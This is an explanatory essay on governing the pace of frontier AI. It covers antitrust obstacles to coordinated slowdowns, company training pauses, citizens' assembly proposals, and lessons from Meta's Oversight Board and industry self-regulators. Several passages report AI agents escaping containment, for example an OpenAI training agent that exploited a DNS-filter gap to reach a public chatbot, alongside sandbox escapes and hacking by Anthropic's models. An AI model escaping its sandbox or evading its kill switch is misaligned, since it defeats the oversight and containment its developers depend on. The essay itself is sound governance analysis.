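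President Trump was unwilling to do that job. On 13 September he acknowledged that some regulation was needed but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Later that month he agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth* reports that he also promised not to allow the industry's "destruction" and announced a government "AI Force".

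Trump's remark about China fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the stag hunt, because he values the lead itself. Amodei partly shares this view. He wants American companies to coordinate their pace but also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A company can therefore be in a stag hunt with American competitors and something closer to a prisoner's dilemma with Chinese ones. Landemore and Tang call this a double problem, since fear of China is the main argument American companies and officials use against binding rules at home.

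### Why the companies can't simply agree

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Any company may slow its AI development on its own, and several may do so at the same time for their own reasons. But if they agree to slow down, they come close to acting as a cartel that restricts supply. Subscribers would get slower improvement for the same monthly price.

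Amodei had warned that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Nine days after his essay came out, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the first test. AI users in Florida and California had sued the four companies, arguing that they restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* explains. The plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement. Three friendly public statements may not be enough, but a private meeting to fix a date for resuming training would be much stronger evidence. This makes a stag hunt harder to organise, because the detailed conversations that would assure each company of the others' cooperation also create the most legal risk.

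Several AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and for exemptions at once (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, since a company could want both safety rules and permission to act before the rules arrive. But a broad exemption could also protect agreements unrelated to safety.

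Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether existing law was already enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion. It probably is in the easier cases. Sharing a report about how an agent escaped a test hardly restricts competition. A common method for testing models restricts it only a little, unless the large companies design a test that small ones can't afford. A joint limit on how fast models may improve would slow the race most, but it is much harder to defend.

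A law that set the limit would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law, under a doctrine the Supreme Court set out in 1961. The doctrine protects appeals to the government such as the July statement, but it wouldn't cover a private deal made while the companies waited for an answer.

### What the companies did next

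OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that first pause to July, after the attack on Hugging Face became public.

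OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when it was training an agent to search an offline copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter for DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

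OpenAI immediately stopped that training run and permanently abandoned it. On 25 September it announced that it was also pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that its safety case, its argument that the work was safe, had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. It promised to continue the pause until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for other gaps. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running.

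According to 北京商报, OpenAI closed the gap with controls in two independent layers of its defences and planned a new training run with extra measures to keep the model on its task. The abandoned run already penalised such escapes, so penalties alone were evidently not enough. OpenAI itself decides when its repairs are good enough to resume training.

OpenAI's decision shows that a leading company will sometimes pause alone despite fierce competition. But it paused to fix a known fault, and it kept its paying customers. A company that waited a year for better safety research would risk far more. OpenAI expects to pause again, so outsiders will have more cases to judge.

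Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and paused non-essential training. According to 北京商报, it did this to address its own models' escapes during cybersecurity tests, so the steps don't count as a response to Amodei's call. Anthropic's evaluators are a response to that call, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that some had begun work by November. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed that September, had encouraged similar steps across the industry.

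In the same essay, Amodei asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. He still didn't consider a complete stop feasible or desirable. Asking for a law is consistent with believing that voluntary restraint isn't enough, whichever game he thinks describes Anthropic's situation.

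### Can one careful company raise everyone's standards?

Amodei accepts that commercial pressure lowers standards, but he thinks a careful company can also raise them through what he calls a "race to the top". He means that Anthropic develops a responsible practice, shows that it is affordable, and makes competitors want to copy it. He is not describing a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

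His most concrete example is recruitment. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that others can use.

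According to Amodei, setting an example works best for a company at the frontier, because competitors pay more attention to it. He admits that staying at the frontier also speeds up the field. Anthropic's approach therefore reduces the danger overall only if its example reduces it by more than its competition adds to it.

Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, argued in October that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its message. Mowshowitz lists Calvin's nine complaints, four of which concern speed: the company was designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on using AI to speed up its own research, and reported that Claude led 26% of its AI development tasks. In two others, about safety rules, Calvin criticised the weaker pause commitment and a second, less demanding framework with no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses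 internally.

The rest concern politics. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders resulted mainly from a misconfiguration, then walked that back. It said that "you can't do safety from second place". It also circulated a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law and, in Calvin's view, make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

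Amodei replied at length. He called the first four ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and defended the framework changes as necessary. He conceded that the company could have handled the political matters better. He then gave his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money or influence. As well as the biology filters, the delay to Mythos and the refusal of the Pentagon's terms, it included:

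- helping to pass California's SB 53 when AI regulation was politically risky, and arguing for a stronger version;
- supporting export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies;
- publishing long reports on its models' risks;
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepts that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic's hand.

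Amodei's reply defends his sincerity better than his theory, because a race to the top also requires other companies to follow, and their record is mixed. Competitors quickly copied the practices that were easier to adopt. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, Google DeepMind followed five months later, and Altman matched the evaluator pledge within hours. But the promise to stop, the hardest part of those frameworks to keep, has since become weaker at all three companies.

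The Pentagon dispute only partly fits a race to the bottom. OpenAI took a contract two days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but then moved close to Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance. Anthropic's refusal probably helped set the standard that critics applied to OpenAI. But OpenAI kept the business and Anthropic didn't, which may discourage the next company from refusing.

Better evidence should emerge over time. It would support Amodei's view if competitors adopted a practice that loses them customers, such as strict biology filters, without being legally required to, and kept it through a quarter of poor financial results. It would support Calvin's view if Anthropic kept loosening its rules whenever a competitor came close, or if its draft bills kept requiring less than state laws already do.

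The hardest case would arise if Anthropic's evaluators found a serious problem in a new model just as a rival was about to overtake the company. If Anthropic released the model anyway, its critics would be right about it. If it waited and the rival did too, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's theory of a race to the top. If it waited and the rival went ahead, Anthropic would have proved its sincerity, but the theory would have failed.

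## What would a democratic public council be?

The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic can check whether the company follows its safety rules, but Anthropic still writes the rules. Several people have proposed that ordinary citizens help write such rules. Their designs range from a panel that picks the values a model should follow to a world assembly that sets limits for the whole industry.

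### A council that chooses model constitutions

Companies write their model constitutions without formal public oversight. An essay in Lawfare points out that, unlike a country's constitution, these documents don't come from a democratic process that signals people's consent. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council to change that.

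A lottery would pick 100 people from across the United States to serve for two years. Before starting, they would spend three months learning how AI works and how developers train models on constitutions. Experts from government and industry would write the course. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, would probably help compile and vet it.

The members would select three constitutions but wouldn't draft any. Candidates could come from frontier developers, some nonprofits and university groups, and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI would analyse the submissions and check that none lacked key parts or posed undue risks. The three selected would last two years. If advances in AI made one of them inadequate, CAISI could call the members back and suggest amendments. The next council could keep, amend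 or replace the constitutions it inherited.

Only developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three constitutions. Larkspur, the imaginary company whose model L-4 went through safety testing earlier, would have three options if the council rejected its own constitution. It could retrain L-4 on a winning one, give up its federal customers, or sell the government a special version and leave everyone else's unchanged. The third option would be possible because Frazier would let developers keep offering models trained to other standards.

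Frazier expects few developers to turn down federal money, and he thinks large firms and nonprofits would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. He is probably right about most developers. But Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract rather than drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, so a developer that cared enough about its own constitution might turn down the money.

Frazier doesn't give a voting rule, and the choice of rule could change the result. Suppose 60 members like strict constitutions, 40 like permissive ones, and everyone votes for three. The 60 could fill all three places. A proportional rule would give the 40 one place, so developers and agencies would still have a choice between different values.

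The size of the council also matters. If 55% of Americans preferred one of two constitutions, about 13% of purely random draws of 100 people would produce a majority for the other. With 450 people, the figure falls below 2%. Balancing the draw by age or region helps only if those traits correlate with opinions. Members may also change their views during the briefing, which is part of the reason for having one. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how the public might judge different proposals.

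CAISI would have no vote, but it would have a great deal of influence. It would screen the candidates, help write the course, measure how the resulting models behave and decide when to call the members back early. It is also part of the executive branch, so a president who wanted faster AI development could put pressure on it.

The council would have no say over how developers test models, when they release them or how fast they train the next ones, so it couldn't have stopped any company from weakening its pause commitment.

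### A global assembly

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed an assembly that would serve as a witness to a joint slowdown. It would deal with the pace of AI development itself, reflect humanity's diversity, and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

If Larkspur and a Chinese rival both promised to stop training for six months, an evaluator inside Larkspur could confirm that its training run had stopped. But the rival might not trust an evaluator whom Larkspur hired, and it would hardly trust an American official more. An assembly with members from both countries and many others could question the evaluators at both companies and publish its conclusions. Its members couldn't inspect a training run themselves, so the evaluators' access would limit their findings.

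A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a way to build up to a global assembly. She, Andrew Sorota and Tang had made the case for random selection three years before that (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*). With a few years to spare, she would still start with meetings in person in as many countries as possible. Because she fears there may not be time, she now proposes three stages, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

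- An online consultation. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, with separate results for regions that disagree.
- A live online deliberation. People would discuss the draft with one another, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
- Citizens' assemblies. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would pass their results to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

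The online consultation is possible because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. Landemore admits that those users don't represent humanity, and that the models summarising their answers have biases of their own. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society. Using models from several companies would at least leave a record of where the models disagreed, though a few companies would still control them all.

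This stage is hard to reconcile with the independence that Landemore and Tang asked for in September. If OpenAI asks the questions and its model summarises the answers, a rival company has little reason to treat the result as neutral. Landemore relies on the later stages to correct the draft, and wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own the process. She also asks governments to provide public funding and commit to acting on the results.

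The two essays also give citizens different work. In one, an assembly writes down what AI is for and can then disband. In the other, citizens witness a slowdown and would have to stay available for as long as it lasted, which makes them much closer to a standing council.

The finished constitution wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners still invoke and whose violators harm their own reputations, though Landemore concedes that plenty of countries violate it every day. Those who refused to take part in the constitution could also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power, but governments and companies would have to impose those penalties.

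A global assembly chosen by lottery leaves out nearly everybody. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang proposes adding more direct democracy, along with local meetings that supply the assembly with knowledge and spread what it learns. Tang has also described how a large assembly can hold a real conversation. According to a transcript on archive.tw, 447 people in a 2024 Taiwanese assembly on online scams sat at tables of ten, and each had to persuade the other nine before an idea went further.

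Some supporters of citizens' assemblies doubt that a global assembly is the right scale. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes assemblies, expects more from local and regional engagement. But Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though it would begin with climate change.

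### An assembly that sets limits for the industry

One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes the most ambitious design, the Global AI Assembly (GAIA). GAIA would consist of citizens' assemblies and a technical body that answers to them. The citizens would decide which risks are unacceptable, which safeguards every company needs and what developers must disclose. The technical body would turn those decisions into enforceable standards.

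For example, the citizens might decide that nobody may release a model that helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The technical body would then have to decide how much help counts, which test measures it and what score fails. Whoever settles those details has a lot of power, as in the companies' own safety frameworks, but the members of the technical body wouldn't work for the company that wants to release the model.

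One Project wants the public to control much more than safety. Public institutions would pay companies to build AI for democratically chosen goals, citizens would decide how to spend a share of the wealth AI creates, and the public would hold a governing stake in large AI companies. GAIA would need to hold those shares and administer the money. City and state assemblies would handle local questions, such as how a city uses AI in its services, and pass their views upward.

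That is a lot of work for one assembly. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes dividing it among parallel citizen juries on safety, economic change, rights and shared global resources, with another jury to resolve conflicts between them.

GAIA would rely mostly on existing governments to enforce its rules through controls on advanced chips, laws such as the EU AI Act, taxes, and conditions on subsidies. Courts and local agreements could help, and the public's shares would give citizens some power inside the companies.

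One Project models GAIA on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The comparison fits GAIA's technical body better than its assemblies, because governments created the agency and sit on its board, whereas GAIA would ask governments to enforce limits set by randomly chosen citizens. One Project thinks GAIA could succeed without China if the democratic states that control the supply of chips cooperated. The United States is the most important of those states, and in September 2026 its president ruled out "putting on brakes".

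### A route into international talks

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with a more modest aim, seeks to connect public deliberations around the world with the meetings where governments discuss AI. According to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, it wants the leaders of those meetings to create "docking points", where they would hear and consider the conclusions of these deliberations. The campaign is targeting the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all 193 member states have a seat, and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

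If a community assembly in Kampala studied the use of AI in hiring, for instance, diplomats in Geneva would have to engage with its recommendations but could reject them. Developers would have no new duties, but the campaign hopes to influence them through public pressure and community audits of AI systems.

Citizens' Track on AI is at an early stage. It lists workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies, and the campaign group Connected by Data was still its interim secretariat. But the track needs no treaty or new law, so it could begin long before GAIA or Frazier's council.

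### Canada's appointed council

A government can set up a public council without any ordinary citizens on it. On 2 October 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) describes it as a 13-member advisory body. The members Carney announced include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former national security adviser Jody Thomas and Michelle Zatlyn, who co-founded the internet company Cloudflare.

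The members advise on the government's AI strategy. This includes speeding up the use of AI, building up Canadian companies, making AI safer and protecting democracy (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, supports them. Carney receives the council's advice, which the government calls independent, but he also picked its members, and Karadeglija's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reports that he will help set its agenda.

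That is normal for an advisory council. Ministers remain accountable for the decisions, and Canadians can vote them out, but Canadians have no say in who sits on the council.

Critics quickly objected to the membership. In AI by All's open letter that month, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, campaigners classified the members by sector and found many from government, universities, finance and technology, but nobody clearly designated to represent civil society. The announcement also named no dedicated representatives of Indigenous peoples, workers, disabled people or young people. The campaigners want seats for such groups, and a separate process that Canada would design with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments.

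Carney could grant all of this without choosing anyone by lottery. A union official would represent an organised group, whereas a randomly chosen member would speak only for herself. A lottery also wouldn't meet the campaigners' demands. About 5% of Canadians are Indigenous, so a random draw for 13 seats would select no Indigenous members about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Even a large assembly that mirrored the population would give Indigenous members about one vote in 20, which is very different from negotiating with Canada as nations.

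### Who would control the money and the evidence?

| | Constitution Council | Global assembly | GAIA | Citizens' Track | Canada's council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sits | 100 Americans | People from around the world | Citizens, with a separate expert body | Members of local and global assemblies | 13 researchers, executives and officials |
| How they get there | Lottery | Lottery | Lottery for the citizens | Depends on the assembly | The prime minister names them |
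| What they decide | Which three constitutions qualify | What AI is for, and whether a slowdown is real | Goals and limits for the industry | What to recommend to governments | What to advise the government |
| Why developers would comply | Federal contracts | Reputation, research and chip deals | Laws, chip controls and public shareholdings | Public pressure | Only if ministers act on the advice |
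| Who pays | Not stated | Companies at first, then governments | Not stated | Funders the campaign hopes to recruit | The federal government |
| Who supplies the evidence | Government and industry experts | AI summaries of public views, and outside evaluators | Experts with competing views | Practitioners who support the assemblies | Largely the members themselves |

The missing funders matter more for the council's independence than for whether it is affordable. Paying the 100 members of Frazier's council $80,000 a year for 27 months would cost $18 million, before staff and travel. That is less than a tenth of the maximum value of each Pentagon agreement that four AI companies signed in 2025. Any of those companies could easily fund the council, but the members might then hesitate to reject that company's constitution.

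Deciding who provides the members' evidence raises a similar problem. Under Frazier's plan, frontier developers would submit constitutions, and industry experts would help teach the members how to judge them. One Project promises that citizens would hear competing perspectives but doesn't explain who would choose the experts.

These bodies would also be too slow to handle an emergency. One Project says a citizens' assembly can produce policy in weeks, but when an agent escaped from OpenAI's training environment in September 2026, a response was needed within minutes. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens could instead set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

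### What developers have offered

OpenAI has made the broadest public statement in favour of democratic control. Its *Our principles*, published in April 2026, commits the company to settling the most important questions about AI through "democratic processes and with egalitarian principles", instead of leaving them to AI companies alone. It doesn't name any decision OpenAI would hand over, and "democratic processes" could mean an act of Congress or a citizens' panel. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* also says it is unclear how this would work while AI companies put millions into lobbying through super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns.

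In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public about AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. One Project adds that the results never became binding. Altman has since said that he and the board make the final decisions about how ChatGPT should behave.

Amodei has presented constitutions partly as a form of disclosure. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that a developer with written principles can tell Congress what it trained its model to follow. Legislators can then object, but disclosure doesn't give them the power to change those principles. According to Frazier, Amodei has also raised the idea of letting existing democratic institutions shape constitutions, but doubted that today's legislatures could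 manage such a technical task. Frazier shares that doubt about Congress, which is one reason he wants a new body.

Anthropic has done somewhat more to involve the public than it has promised. In 2023 it worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and Claude itself. Landemore argues that Anthropic has shown public input can work and lacks only the will to use it. In 2025 the company interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week, though mainly about how they used AI and what they hoped for from it.

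Meta has consulted more people in organised discussions than either company. Its 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality involved nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, and Meta has held two more forums on generative AI, each with over 1,000 people. Landemore wants Meta to turn these one-off pilots into a permanent institution. Google DeepMind has built the "Habermas Machine", an AI system that helps large groups find statements they can agree on, but it doesn't give anyone a say over Gemini. Mistral's chief executive would leave military choices to defence ministries, which would make elected governments responsible but give citizens no direct role.

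No frontier developer appears to have offered a body of citizens binding authority over anything. A company could do so without a law requiring it. Anthropic's trustees, for example, choose their own successors, and in October 2026 they could have asked a citizens' panel to fill an empty seat.

AI developers remain in charge of the new oversight they are building. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a self-funded Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate incident reports and tests before release. Austin argues that any such structure should at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and considers this one no more democratic than the federal government's erratic approach.

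## How well do company-funded and industry-run overseers work?

Meta funds an Oversight Board that has ruled on posts on Facebook and Instagram since January 2021. The board is probably the best-documented case of a technology company letting outsiders overrule it, although the board doesn't supervise how Meta trains AI models.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board in 2019, so it can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But the money runs out, and the Board depends on Meta for more. Meta added $150 million in 2022 and then $30 million to cover costs through 2027, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). In 2026 it paid another $13 million to keep the Board running until 2028, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Social Media Today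 wrote that this renewal "wasn't a given". Board members who want the institution to survive therefore have a reason not to anger Meta too much, even if nobody at Meta threatens them.

Facebook (now Meta) chose the first four co-chairs of its Oversight Board, who then picked the other founding members together with the company. Now a committee of sitting members selects new ones, and the trustees formally appoint them. Facebook also appointed the first trustees. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling. The Board is independent of Meta's managers, but most of its members are prominent professionals, such as law professors, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark, so it isn't representative of Meta's users.

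The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, and Meta must obey unless that would break the law. All three types of case ruling are binding, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Meta doesn't have to follow the Board's recommendations about its rules and only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days.

In 2024 Meta's Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of those 65 cases, Meta reversed its own decision after the Board selected the case but before it ruled. The US Supreme Court also turns away most petitions, but lower courts must follow its precedents. Meta's moderators, by contrast, follow Meta's rules, so the Board's wider influence depends on whether Meta accepts its recommendations.

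The Oversight Board reports that 74% of its 317 recommendations are implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, work the company already does. Its breakdown from August 2025 covers 315 of them:

| What happened to the recommendation | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
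| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined it | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The top four rows add up to 77%, a little more than the Board's own figure. But only 34% of the recommendations have public proof of at least partial implementation. Social Media Today wrote that Meta had "ultimately implemented 75%" of them, an easy misreading of the Board's number. In its progress list for the second half of 2025, Meta counted 21 of 89 recommendations as complete.

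Some of the changes affected many people. On the Board's advice, Meta began letting users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short exercise. Nearly three million people started it in three months, and more than 80% of them finished. Meta also ended its near-total ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr") about people it classes as dangerous. Under the ban, the word had led to more removals than any other. Meta would probably not have made all these changes without outside pressure, though nobody can say how many it would have made anyway.

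### The rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigration and gender identity. Hetzner (2025), in *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision*, reported that the company's Oversight Board had not expected the decision. In its first public response, which was mild, the Board acknowledged that many American users saw the old programme as politically biased and said it looked forward to learning the details from Meta "in the coming weeks".

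The Board was much harsher in April, when it decided 11 cases under the new rules. BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* quotes its complaint that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without publishing any review of the effects on human rights. The Board could rule on individual posts and ask Meta to assess the harm, but it could not restore the fact-checkers or the old rules. Three of the posts supported the riots in Britain in summer 2024, and the Board ordered Meta to remove them about eight months after the riots ended.

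Later in 2025, Meta asked the Board for advice on extending Community Notes, the system in which users add context to posts, to other countries. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) presents this request and the Board's first review of how Meta disables accounts as signs of the Board's growing role. This does extend the Board's work, but Meta chose to ask about the expansion abroad and had not asked about the original decision in the United States.

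Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board itself became more permissive towards harmful speech after the changes. If so, the cause could be capture (an overseer's drift towards serving those it oversees) or a sincere change of mind about free speech. A handful of rulings is too little evidence to tell which.

The Board's limits matter for AI because a developer's decision to weaken its safety framework is much more like Meta's January 2025 decision than a dispute over one post. An AI council modelled on the Board could decide whether a company had followed its own rules in a particular case, but it could not stop the company from rewriting them.

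### When Facebook let its users vote

Facebook had earlier tried a more democratic system. From 2009 it let users vote on major changes to its terms and privacy policies, and promised to follow the result if at least 30% of users voted.

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Choice | What Facebook did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new documents | Adopted them |
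| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.038% | 87% for the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 0.07% | 88% for the old documents | Adopted the new ones |

In 2009 Facebook waived the turnout threshold and accepted the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Most voters had backed the documents the company wanted. In December 2012 most voters opposed the company's proposed changes, and it applied the threshold. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, wrote for Facebook that the company had made substantial efforts to get people to vote, by email and in their news feeds. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) explains that the changes also abolished users' right to vote on future changes.

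By then Facebook had about a billion users, so 300 million would have had to vote within a week, about 450 times as many as did. Facebook's lawyer had said in 2009 that the company would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it was still 30% three years later. Researchers quoted in that article had already called the exercise "democracy theatre".

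Facebook reasonably worried that the 589,141 people who cared enough to vote might not think like the other billion users. A random sample of a thousand users would have been a much better guide to what users wanted, which is one argument for sortition. But no method of choosing the voters would have helped if the company could still abolish the vote when it lost.

### Two ethics boards that fell apart

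Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, who ran the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. James's defenders argued that a council on ethics should include conservatives. When a company picks each member, people treat every appointment as an endorsement, so a council chosen by lottery would have avoided some of that fight.

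The ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, lasted longer and achieved more. In 2019 it recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine members, a majority of the board, resigned in June.

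Axon paused the project amid the criticism. So the members probably had more influence by resigning than by voting, but they could resign only once. The company had taken their advice when it was fairly convenient and ignored it when its chief executive felt strongly.

### How brokers and nuclear operators police themselves

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. The AI companies' current plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms.

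The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. It gets this power from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it. The law requires almost every firm that trades for the public to join FINRA, so a firm can't stay in business and escape a fine by quitting. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can discipline FINRA itself. In November 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body probably can't hold that power alone.

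FINRA's record is mixed. It inspected the firm of Bernard Madoff, a former Nasdaq chairman, but missed his enormous fraud. The SEC missed it too, despite detailed tips. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru found that 7% of American advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many kept their jobs or soon found new ones. But the researchers could discover this only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, and no AI overseer publishes such records for developers.

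American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the member companies' chief executives together, so an executive whose plant did badly has to face his peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

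INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO had more influence after the shutdown. Its president wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left within months.

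Joseph Rees titled his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because another accident like Three Mile Island could have ruined every nuclear operator. AI developers share this kind of risk only in part. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, but a smaller scandal at xAI might send customers to Anthropic. Electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers. AI companies would therefore have more reason to hide their mistakes from one another.

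### What happened when nobody could punish chemical companies

The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the trade association promised to follow shared codes on pollution and safety. In its first decade, the programme didn't require outside checks on whether companies followed the codes, and the association had no real penalty for companies that broke them.

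King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions that American factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. For each factory, they estimated how much a plant of that size and industry would normally emit, weighting chemicals by toxicity. They scored companies on how far their factories were above or below that level, and compared how fast the scores of members and non-members improved.

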